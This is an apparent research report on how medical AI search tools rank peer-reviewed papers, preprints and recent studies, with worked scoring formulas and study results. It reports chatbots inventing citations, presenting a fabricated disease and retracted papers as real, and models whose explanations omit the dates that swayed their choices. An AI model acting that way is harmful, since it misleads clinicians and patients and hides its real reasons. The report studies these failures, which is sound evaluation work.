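A search tool that excludes preprints from its corpus in effect gives peer review infinite weight, because an unreviewed trial can't appear in the results, however relevant or new it is.

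In a July 2026 press release, OpenEvidence describes the decisions clinicians make with its tool as "grounded in peer-reviewed medical literature". But *Why Was This Source Cited?*, an announcement on the company's website, lists sources beyond journal articles, including clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials, many of which never go through a journal's peer review. The announcement doesn't mention preprints.

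UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* describes the tool as covering over 35 million peer-reviewed publications in PubMed, but PubMed also contains preprints, which a copy of it would include unless someone filtered them out.

Outsiders have trouble checking OpenEvidence's sources and update schedule. The same wiki page quotes a librarian, Michelle Kraft, who could not assess the sources because the site requires an American clinician's identification number. According to a Quinnipiac University library guide, nobody outside the company knows when it adds new data. During an outbreak, the timing of those additions matters as much as the policy on preprints.

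Unreviewed results can also enter a reviewed-only corpus through systematic reviews. Pennic reports that OpenEvidence partners with Cochrane and shows its systematic reviews to doctors. The 2023 Cochrane review of interleukin-6 drugs used two preprints and five unpublished trials, so a doctor who reads it benefits from unreviewed trials that someone has at least checked. Hill's review of ivermectin brought in Elgazzar's preprint the same way.

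Some tools deliberately include preprints. *AI-Driven Search for Infectious Disease Research, Streamlining Information Access and Discoverability* (Mensah, Driver and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that The Global Health Network built for the mpox outbreak. The pilot searches PubMed, medRxiv, bioRxiv, reports from the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and selected social media feeds. The paper is a preprint, and the journal *JMIR AI* stopped considering it in October 2025. With sources this mixed, a reviewed trial, a preprint and a social media post may all match the same question, so ranking matters much more.

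General chatbots that search the open web can find the preprint, the journal article and the news stories about both. The pages they cite tend to be recent. For questions about cars, *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the median age of cited pages was 148 to 217 days for AI answer engines and 493 days for Google's search results. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive questions were less than about a month old, compared with 32% for all questions. A page's age was almost unrelated to its position in the answer, so recency seems to affect which pages the engine selects but not how it orders them. Both studies counted only pages with a date, and neither can show whether the engines prefer new pages or the web has more of them on current topics.

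### OpenEvidence's labels and grades

OpenEvidence puts three labels on references to explain why it cited them:

- **Highly Relevant:** the company's retrieval algorithm indicates that the source can directly answer the question.
- **Top Journal:** the research appeared in a highly regarded journal, such as the *Lancet* or the *New England Journal of Medicine*.
- **New Research:** the research came out within a year of the question.

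If the labels had existed in May 2020, the Surgisphere paper in the *Lancet* could have received all three. The one-year window can help with a question about blood pressure, but it is also too wide for an outbreak, because every paper on a six-month-old disease falls within it. In December 2020, the March study from Marseille and the October article from RECOVERY would both have counted as new research on hydroxychloroquine, although they reached opposite conclusions. The announcement defines the labels but omits how much the date or the journal affects a source's rank.

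EvidenceGrade, which OpenEvidence launched in July 2026, looks at the studies themselves. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, described the steps in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first classifies the question to decide whether it can grade an answer. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A model weighs the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are across sources, and how directly they apply to the question. The result is one letter for the evidence behind the answer:

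| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs for the question: randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-run prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Suitable designs with notable limits, such as few patients or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limits |
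| D | Case reports, case series, preclinical data or reasoning from biological mechanisms |
| U | The system could not assign a grade |

Peer review isn't one of these criteria, and date matters only in the requirement that guidelines be current. By their wording, the RECOVERY result on dexamethasone should get an A whether it appears as a preprint or a journal article. The invented comparison of 80 patients would probably get a C, and many answers in the third week of an outbreak should get a D.

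A prospective cohort study can receive an A where no better design is achievable, whereas a GRADE panel would traditionally start the same study at low certainty. A doctor who knows GRADE could therefore easily mistake an A for "high certainty".

The grade also covers only the evidence the system retrieved. In late June 2020, an answer about corticosteroids from a corpus without preprints would have relied on SARS studies and a few observational studies. The answer would have been wrong, but it should have received a poor grade, which would have been a useful warning. Fierce Healthcare's report does not compare the letter grades with expert panels' ratings of the same evidence.

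### How META-RAG scores an article

OpenEvidence's ranking method is proprietary, but the researchers behind *META-RAG* published theirs. The system works from over four million PubMed articles and handles each question in six steps:

1. It compares the question with titles, abstracts and subject headings, and retrieves 15 articles.
2. It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type, then sorts the articles by date. The newest get one more point, and older ones get less in tiers.
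3. A language model answers three questions about the article's methods. The researchers designed this step around randomisation, blinding, complete data and bias. The answers and the points from step 2 produce a reliability score, *r*.
4. A language model labels each article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to each possible answer. The system then measures how much of the disagreement each article causes. It drops the articles that cause the most, unless their reliability score is above a set threshold.
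5. A language model compares the patient in the question with the population, treatment and outcomes in the article. A weighted sum of the three comparisons gives a match score, *T*.
6. The final score is *r*² × *T*, and the top one to four articles go to the model that writes the answer.

Squaring the points increases the effect of the date bonus. Leaving aside the model's assessment of the methods, if the bonus raises an article from 5 points to 6, its squared score rises from 25 to 36, or by 44%. An older article of the same type would have to match the patient 44% better to score the same. One point is also the gap between adjacent levels of publication type, so a brand-new article can tie with an old one from the level above.

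Step 4 is risky in an outbreak. Suppose 14 of the 15 articles oppose a treatment and one supports it. Removing that one article would end the disagreement, so the formula attributes all of the disagreement to it, and the article is kept only if its reliability score clears the threshold. A large randomised trial that overturned earlier studies would probably clear it, but so might a fabricated trial with a convincing account of its methods. The step might also remove a sound observational study that reports the first sign of harm.

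None of the six steps uses review status. The closest input is the citation subset, a PubMed field that marks certain groups of journals. PubMed also lists "preprint" as a publication type, so a builder could easily score preprints separately. *Med-R³* (2025), another medical system, has a model sort evidence into six levels, from meta-analyses down to expert opinion, and the sorting instructions don't mention peer review either.

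*META-RAG* tested the method on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The table shows the percentage of 5,000 questions that Qwen-2.5 models of five sizes answered correctly. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model size | No articles | Articles the model ranked itself | META-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| 1.5 | 35.1 | 28.5 | 30.8 |
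| 7 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| 14 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| 32 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

META-RAG's ranking beat the model's own ranking at every model size. The gain over using no articles was at most 2.5 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better without them. The two columns with articles show the best of four settings, which slightly inflates their scores.

The paper's headline gain of 11.4 points comes from a smaller test with a different model, Llama 3 8B, which scored 44.0% with META-RAG and 32.6% with shuffled articles. The model scored 38.7% without any articles, so META-RAG improved on that score by 5.3 points.

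The researchers also tested the method with one part removed at a time. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 40.0% without the reliability score, to 38.7% without the disagreement filter and to 34.7% without the patient match, which checks whether the evidence is direct. Removing the patient match caused the largest drop, though each figure could be off by five or six points if these tests used the same 300 questions as the main comparison. The researchers never removed the date bonus alone, and exam questions would be a poor test of it because they have settled answers.

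### A score with a date term and a review term

A simpler formula shows how date and peer review trade off:

*score = relevance + a × 0.5^(age ÷ h) + b × reviewed*

Relevance runs from 0 to 1. The middle term, the recency weight, starts at *a* for a document published today and halves every *h* days. The last term, the review-status weight, adds *b* if the document was peer reviewed and nothing otherwise. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a version without the review-status weight to search cybersecurity records. By default, it gives relevance a weight of 0.7 and date 0.3, with a half-life of 14 days.

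Suppose a doctor asks whether an antiviral reduces deaths from a virus that is now spreading, and the system finds three documents:

- a preprint of a randomised trial, 7 days old, with a relevance of 0.70
- a peer-reviewed cohort study, 365 days old, with a relevance of 0.72
- a peer-reviewed meta-analysis, five years (1,825 days) old, with a relevance of 0.80

With *a* at 0.3 and a half-life of one year, the cohort study scores 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.87 before any credit for peer review. The table gives the full ranking for three half-lives and three values of *b*.

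| Half-life | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Preprint 0.91, meta-analysis 0.80, cohort 0.72 | Preprint 0.91, meta-analysis 0.90, cohort 0.82 | Meta-analysis 1.00, cohort 0.92, preprint 0.91 |
| 1 year | Preprint 1.00, cohort 0.87, meta-analysis 0.81 | Preprint 1.00, cohort 0.97, meta-analysis 0.91 | Cohort 1.07, meta-analysis 1.01, preprint 1.00 |
| 5 years | Preprint 1.00, cohort 0.98, meta-analysis 0.95 | Cohort 1.08, meta-analysis 1.05, preprint 1.00 | Cohort 1.18, meta-analysis 1.15, preprint 1.00 |

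Any of the three documents can rank first. The preprint stays first only while the review term *b* is smaller than its lead over the highest-scoring reviewed document. That lead is 0.11 with a half-life of 14 days, 0.13 with one year and 0.02 with five years, so whether a given value of *b* changes the top result can depend on the half-life.

As the right-hand column shows, cutting the half-life from a year to 14 days moves the five-year-old meta-analysis, the oldest document, to the top. The cohort study loses its whole date credit of 0.15 and the preprint loses about 0.08, but the meta-analysis had almost no date credit to begin with. A builder who shortens the half-life to favour new research can therefore raise the rank of an old paper.

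The formula also has no term for study quality, so it can't distinguish a sound preprint like RECOVERY from an unreliable one like Elgazzar. Every order in the right-hand column is wrong for the first kind, and every order in the left-hand column is wrong for the second. The right pair of values depends on the decision the doctor faces, so no single pair will suit every question.

### How builders set the half-life

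Some existing software uses very short half-lives. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) reports a 30-day half-life in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and adjustable settings in the search database Qdrant. With Grofsky's 14-day half-life, a year-old document keeps about one 70-millionth of its original recency score, so the formula barely distinguishes a trial published last year from one published in 1990.

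*Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* also distinguishes adding the date term to relevance from multiplying relevance by it. Multiplying lowers old papers' scores much more, so a highly relevant old paper can still rank well when the terms are added but almost never when they are multiplied. With multiplication and a one-year half-life, the preprint in the example would score 0.69, the cohort study 0.36 and the meta-analysis 0.03.

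Using one half-life for everything is also crude. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives different kinds of fact different shelf lives. In its medical example, a note of the current cancer treatment in a patient's record has a shelf life of 98 days and keeps 90% of its freshness after ten days. The same idea would suit research papers, because an estimate of a variant's severity goes out of date in months, while a finding about how the kidneys clear a drug can hold for decades.

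Grofsky tested whether a date term brings up new material by checking whether the newest relevant record appeared in the top ten results. It never did when the search ranked by similarity alone. With the date term, it appeared every time in tests on an artificial dataset and 60% of the time in tests on descriptions of software flaws. In tests on 849,579 logon records, it appeared every time after he tuned the date term's weight for those data, but never with the default weight taken from the artificial dataset. A medical search tool that used a weight set for another field could also fail every time.

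Reranking also can't promote a document that the system never fetched. Grofsky scored the whole collection because the newest relevant record was often not among the closest matches. An unsettled name for a new virus could cause the same problem.

### Date preferences that nobody set

Many systems use a language model to rerank results. If its input includes dates, the model may favour newer documents even when the ranking formula has no date term.

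Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rank them again. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025 and each one above it got a date a year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. In the new rankings, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

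This design probably exaggerates the effect. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that replaced one of them made the top ten newer, whatever the reason for the change. Fang and colleagues do not report repeating the ranking without dates, which would show how much the order changes even when no dates are shown.

Their test with pairs of passages is more convincing. Four models chose between passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and had the models choose again. The models reversed 9% to 25% of their choices. Within each model family, the larger model reversed fewer choices overall. The passages were not medical, and all seven models in the study are now old.

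Newer models show a similar preference. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of product reviews that differed in only one respect, and recorded which review each model cited first. When one review was dated 2026 and the other 2019, even the least affected model favoured the newer one by odds of about 14 to 1. When only one review had a date, the effect was much weaker and inconsistent. These results may not carry over fully to medicine, because shoppers have good reason to prefer current prices.

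Most of the models also favored confident wording over wording full of "might" and "possibly". If that holds for research papers, a model might cite a preprint instead of the journal version, because journal versions sometimes add a caveat to the preprint's conclusion.

A date may influence a model's choice without appearing in the model's explanation. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that compared two answers tended to pick the one labeled as recent. On one of the two question sets, four of the six models never mentioned the date in their explanations.

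There is less evidence of a built-in preference for prestigious journals. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims from medicine and three other fields, with citations to venues at four levels of prestige. The venue's prestige had a negligible effect on the models' errors. Models do seem to distinguish between broader kinds of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, though repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. Neither experiment compared a preprint with a journal article.

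A system that shows dates to its reranker may weight recency more heavily than its builders chose, with no matching weight for peer review. The builders could avoid this by hiding dates during reranking and adding the date term to the ranking score afterwards. Dates can still affect the answer itself. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), swapping the dates attached to documents changed the models' answers.

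### Restricting a chatbot to trusted sites

Builders can also limit a general chatbot to a list of approved websites, which is called whitelisting. Masanneck's *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* measured the effect in March 2025 with 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. Three models from the AI search company Perplexity answered each question four times using the open web and four times using only the academy's website and its journals' website. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which setting had produced it.

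| Perplexity model | Correct with the open web | Correct with the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5% on the same questions. The weakest model gained the most, and its answers were worse when they cited a news site, blog or general health portal. The strongest model showed no significant link between source type and answer quality, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor pages.

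The test favoured whitelisting, since the answers came from guidelines on the approved sites. Masanneck points out that the questions were partly paraphrased and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader collection. He suggests repeating the test with European guidelines as the approved source, which would be fairer. By contrast, in the third week of an outbreak there may be no guideline, and the approved sites may have nothing or still carry advice based on an earlier virus. Whoever builds a whitelist also needs to decide explicitly whether to include medRxiv, a reputable site that hosts unreviewed papers.

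### General chatbots against clinical tools

If a carefully chosen corpus were the main thing that mattered, clinical tools should beat general chatbots. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found the opposite. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, it compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

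| Test | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 medical exam questions | Up to 97.4% | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 500 realistic health conversations (HealthBench) | 77.0% to 88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

In a further test, 12 clinicians rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked a general chatbot during their work. The clinicians didn't know which system had written each answer. They preferred the general models and, as CED Clinic reports, rated the clinical tools about the same as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

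Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion with mostly newer models. In their study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence's share of wins was higher than its share of losses by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 points for the quality of its sources.

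That 39-point lead is weaker evidence about sources than it seems, because the doctors in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and could judge the sources only from how the answers described them. Results were similar among doctors who did see the citations. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the survey, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller but still present among doctors without accounts.

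Each side did best on questions from its own kind of users, which may explain part of the conflict. It can't explain all of it, because both studies also used HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence trailed badly on them in the *Nature Medicine* study but led in Feng and colleagues' smaller sample. The grading method probably matters a good deal, since HealthBench normally scores an answer against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked doctors which of two answers was better.

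*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a heated dispute over the *Nature Medicine* result and a lack of independent evaluations of whether patients do better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than any in these two studies, so the rankings are out of date.

Neither comparison shows whether favouring reviewed sources helps, because the tools differ in their models and instructions as well as in what they search. The whitelisting experiment is more informative on that point because it changed the sources and kept the model the same. The same design could compare a corpus with preprints to one without them, using questions from the early weeks of an outbreak.

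## What language models do with the sources they retrieve

After ranking its sources, a search tool passes the top few to a language model, which can still give a bad answer even when the sources are good. The model may cite the wrong passage, rely on what it learned in training instead of the sources, or repeat a finding without mentioning that it has not been peer reviewed.

### Choosing what to cite

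*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* tracked evidence from the search to the final answer. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old, each answered 200 questions twice, once with 16 retrieved passages and once with none. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers listed the facts a good answer to each question had to contain. Eighteen medical experts then checked whether those facts appeared in the retrieved passages, in the passages the model cited, and in its answer.

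The search found nothing relevant for 62 of the 200 questions (31%). GPT-4o included references in at least 185 of its answers, so at least 47 answers had references despite the search finding nothing relevant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Share of relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| References that matched no retrieved passage | 11.1% | 34.5% |
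| Answers rated factual, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers rated factual, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

The models supplied the unmatched references themselves. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama.

Llama and GPT-4o were both wrong more often when they cited an irrelevant passage. Llama's statements were factual 94.0% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.3% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% against 95.2%.

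### Knowledge from before the outbreak

A model's training data don't include diseases that appear after its cutoff date, so if the search fails, the model can only answer from older knowledge. The doctor with a pneumonia patient in the third week of a new coronavirus outbreak might then get advice based on SARS, with nothing in the wording to show it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* cites an evaluation in which language models similarly struggled with questions about newly approved drugs.

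Retrieval can make a model leave out facts it would otherwise include. When the search missed a required fact, Llama included that fact 46.7% of the time if it answered without any passages, but only 39.4% of the time if it had them. GPT-4o dropped from 58.1% to 56.4%. Retrieval helped when the search found the fact and the model cited the passage containing it. In those cases, the share rose from 51.9% to 57.1% for Llama and from 63.7% to 66.8% for GPT-4o.

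The researchers then rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. On five sets of medical questions, this gave better average accuracy than ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tried, but the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval. Most exam questions have settled answers that a model could have learned in training, but even a strong model would need retrieval in an outbreak to use trials published after its training ended.

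### When the studies disagree

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the retrieved studies conflict. They took leaflets for 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, turned six standard headings into questions, such as "How do I use ABACAVIR?", and used the leaflet text as the correct answer. For each question, they searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and kept up to 20, spread across the years, favouring the most cited in each year. They found abstracts for 1,074 of the medicines, with an average of about 14 for each question that had any.

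To measure contradiction, software paired similar sentences from different abstracts, and a classifier trained on biomedical text estimated the probability that one sentence contradicted the other. The highest probability became the score for that pair of abstracts. Each abstract's score was the average of its pair scores with all the other abstracts found for the question.

Each model then answered from five abstracts chosen in one of three ways: the five most contradictory, the five least contradictory, or the five that ranked highest on a formula the paper calls "most similar". With the paper's settings, that formula works out to:

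*score = 0.49 × similarity to the question − 0.21 × similarity to the closest other abstract + 0.30 × recency*

The recency term ranges from 0 for the oldest abstract in the set to 1 for the newest. It rewards newer abstracts, although the paper describes it as a measure of diversity over time.

The table gives each model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet. Higher is better.

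| Model | "Most similar" | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| **Average** | **0.131** | **0.118** | **0.114** |

The paper reports an average drop of 18.2% from the first condition to the last, but its own scores give 12.6%. It attributes the drop to contradictions. Scores had already fallen by 9.3% with the least contradictory abstracts, which suggests that contradictions explain only part of it. Those abstracts differed from the first set mainly in not having been chosen for relevance or recency. Going from the least to the most contradictory abstracts lowered scores by only another 3.5%, so contradiction accounts for about a quarter of the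 total drop.

Even that quarter is hard to interpret, because ROUGE-1 counts shared words and so gives "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" nearly the same score. A doctor would most want to know whether a model reported the disagreement, picked one side or blended the two into advice that neither study supports, and ROUGE-1 can't show that either.

The effect of age is even less clear. Javadi and colleagues chose abstracts from different years but didn't compare answers based on old and new ones. They found that abstracts with high contradiction scores became more common over time and made up around half or more of those from 2010 onwards. They see this partly as a sign of research overturning earlier views. Newer abstracts may also score higher because they are longer, since more sentences make more pairs and raise the chance that one pair scores high.

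All five models are small by current standards, and newer ones may handle conflicting sources better. The study gives some evidence that irrelevant abstracts hurt answers more than contradictory ones, at least on this measure.

### When the studies are wrong

A harder test is whether a model can combine a set of studies into one conclusion, as a meta-analysis does. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) uses 81 published meta-analyses that drew on 2,250 studies in all. Seven models each generated a conclusion for every meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies. Three other language model runs scored these conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. On a sample of 20, these scores correlated fairly well with those given by nine people with medical or biological training.

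In one version of the test, the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract before giving it to the models. The table shows four of the seven models.

| Model | Title only | All the right abstracts | Search among 25,000 abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 3.16 | 3.17 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 2.00 | 2.79 | 2.94 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 1.00 |
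| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 2.58 | 2.31 | 0.98 |

The best score was 3.17, on fairly easy material. Ha and colleagues had kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions Gemini 2.5 Flash judged could be worked out from the abstracts, and the same model later got the top score. The two stronger models did about as well when they had to find the abstracts among thousands of irrelevant ones. Medical training helped MedGemma a little, but the difference from plain Gemma was not statistically significant once both had the right abstracts.

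When given reversed abstracts, all seven models wrote coherent but false conclusions, and they scored lower than they had with no evidence. The test is somewhat unfair, since the models had no true abstract to compare with the false ones. It also doesn't show what they would do with one fabricated trial among several genuine ones, as in the ivermectin meta-analyses. Still, a specialist would probably have noticed that every abstract contradicted what the field knew. With a new disease there is much less knowledge to check against, so the model can't be relied on to detect a false study.

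The same experiment shows why text-similarity scores are a poor guide to medical accuracy. On BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, o4-mini's conclusions scored 0.835 when drawn from the true abstracts and 0.840 when drawn from the reversed ones. The scores in *Contradictions in Context* all measure similarity between texts, so a dangerous answer could also score well on them.

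### The invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, supposedly a pink discoloration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. They wanted to see whether chatbots would filter it out. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 report in *Nature*, reports that the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server.

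The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), appeared on Preprints.org on 26 April. It described software that could supposedly recognise the disease in photographs with 92% accuracy. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024), followed on 6 May and described a randomised trial in which people sat under blue lamps for four weeks.

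Both papers contained obvious jokes. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser". The team thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS *Enterprise* and credited the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. The results section of the first preprint includes the statement "this entire paper is made up", and the trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals".

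But the abstract of the first preprint contains none of these plain warnings. It gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 and the 92% accuracy in ordinary scientific prose. The only clue is that its "blue light" has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. A search system that stores only abstracts would have left out the plain warnings before the text reached the model. Splitting the full paper into passages could also separate the findings from the warnings and from the server's label "not peer-reviewed".

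According to Smithsonian magazine, three chatbots were treating the disease as real in April 2024:

- Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition".
- Google's Gemini explained that too much blue light causes it.
- OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

Some of the answers came from questions that named bixonimania, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

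A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, then mentioned the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in November 2024, reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a source for it. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. According to the retraction notice, three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, left the editors without confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

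The preprints stayed online longer than the article. The server withdrew the second one on 10 April 2026, 704 days after posting it, and the notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content". The first preprint is also no longer available.

A search tool limited to peer-reviewed papers would have had no source for bixonimania until 27 November 2024, then one for the next 16 months.

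### How much the bixonimania case can show

The case shows that widely used chatbots can repeat claims about an obviously fabricated disease, and that a journal's authors, reviewers and editors can too. Neither magazine published how many questions the team asked or how many answers mentioned the disease, so the case does not show how often this happens. A search for an invented word is also unusually easy to fool, because only the fake pages contain it.

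It also does not show that preprints were to blame. The first one was posted on 26 April, so if the chatbots gave their answers in April, only answers from the last five days of the month could have drawn on it, and none could have drawn on the second. The blog posts were already online, and Osmanovic Thunström noticed chatbots using both the posts and the preprints. The disease appeared in the chatbots' answers quickly, which suggests that they found it by searching the web, because training a new model on new pages normally takes months.

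Osmanovic Thunström also believes the *Cureus* article made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but she gave Scientific American no before-and-after figures.

A controlled test would use several invented diseases. Some would appear only in blog posts, some only in preprints and some only in journal articles, with and without a warning in the abstract. The researchers would ask every chatbot the same questions many times. Publishing the fakes on the open web would leave more false papers for real patients and authors to find. Adding them to a private copy of a search tool's corpus would be safer, and would let the researchers see exactly which document the model used.

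### Retracted papers in AI answers

Chatbots can also recommend real papers that journals have retracted. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT described one study as peer reviewed and the most directly relevant, but the journal had retracted it in April 2017.

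They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper from the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* as the "one authoritative citation". The journal had retracted it in July 2024 because of falsified data.

Old training data might explain the second answer but can't easily explain the first, because the soy study was retracted more than five years before ChatGPT existed. A more likely reason is that a paper and its retraction notice are separate documents. The *Cureus* notice, for example, has its own identifier and entry in PubMed's full-text archive. A model can be trained on the article, or retrieve it, without the notice. The soy study had also been peer reviewed, so a tool that checks only for peer review would have accepted it.

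People also cite retracted papers. The soy study received 19 of its 94 citations after it was retracted, and the TIGIT paper received 60 of its 529. Two hand-picked answers can't show whether chatbots do better or worse than human authors. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of retracted papers, ask a chatbot questions that each paper would answer, and count how often it cites the paper with and without a warning. They would need to run the same test on similar papers that haven't been retracted, because a chatbot that rarely cites anything would otherwise look safe.

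### One study counted as three

By the end of 2024, anyone searching for bixonimania could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article. All five could be traced to one team that had invented the condition, though they looked like separate sources. A milder version of this problem occurs with genuine research whenever a search returns a preprint, its revision and the journal article that followed.

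Suppose someone asks a tool whether a new antiviral reduces deaths, and only two trials exist. In trial A, 20 of 200 treated patients died, compared with 32 of 200 untreated patients. In trial B, 50 of 500 treated patients died, compared with 48 of 500 untreated patients. The corpus contains trial A three times, as a first preprint, a revised preprint and an article, but trial B only once. The table pools the results by the method used earlier for tocilizumab.

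| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without | Pooled risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trial counted once | 70 of 700 | 80 of 700 | 0.88 (0.64 to 1.19) |
| Trial A counted three times | 110 of 1,100 | 144 of 1,100 | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.97) |

The evidence is inconclusive when each trial is counted once. When trial A is counted three times, the drug seems to prevent about a quarter of deaths, and the interval no longer includes 1. The underlying trials are the same, but 800 of the 2,200 patients in the second row are duplicates from trial A.

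A language model rarely does this arithmetic, but it can make the same error by writing that three studies found a benefit and one did not. The copies also take up space, so if the model reads only five documents and three are versions of trial A, it has room for only two others.

Versions of the same study may differ, which makes it easier to mistake them for separate studies. For example, the two preprints of the lopinavir/ritonavir trial reported different patient numbers and side-effect rates. A model that retrieved both could reasonably treat them as two small trials with roughly similar results.

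Penalising similar text, as the formula in *Contradictions in Context* does, is not a good solution because it can push both versions of a relevant trial out of the answer. Suppose two versions are nearly identical, so their similarity to each other is about 1, and both score 0.80 for similarity to the question. Without the recency term, each gets 0.49 × 0.80 − 0.21 × 1, or 0.18. A less relevant abstract that scores 0.70 for similarity to the question and 0.60 for similarity to its closest neighbour gets 0.22, so it ranks above both versions of the trial.

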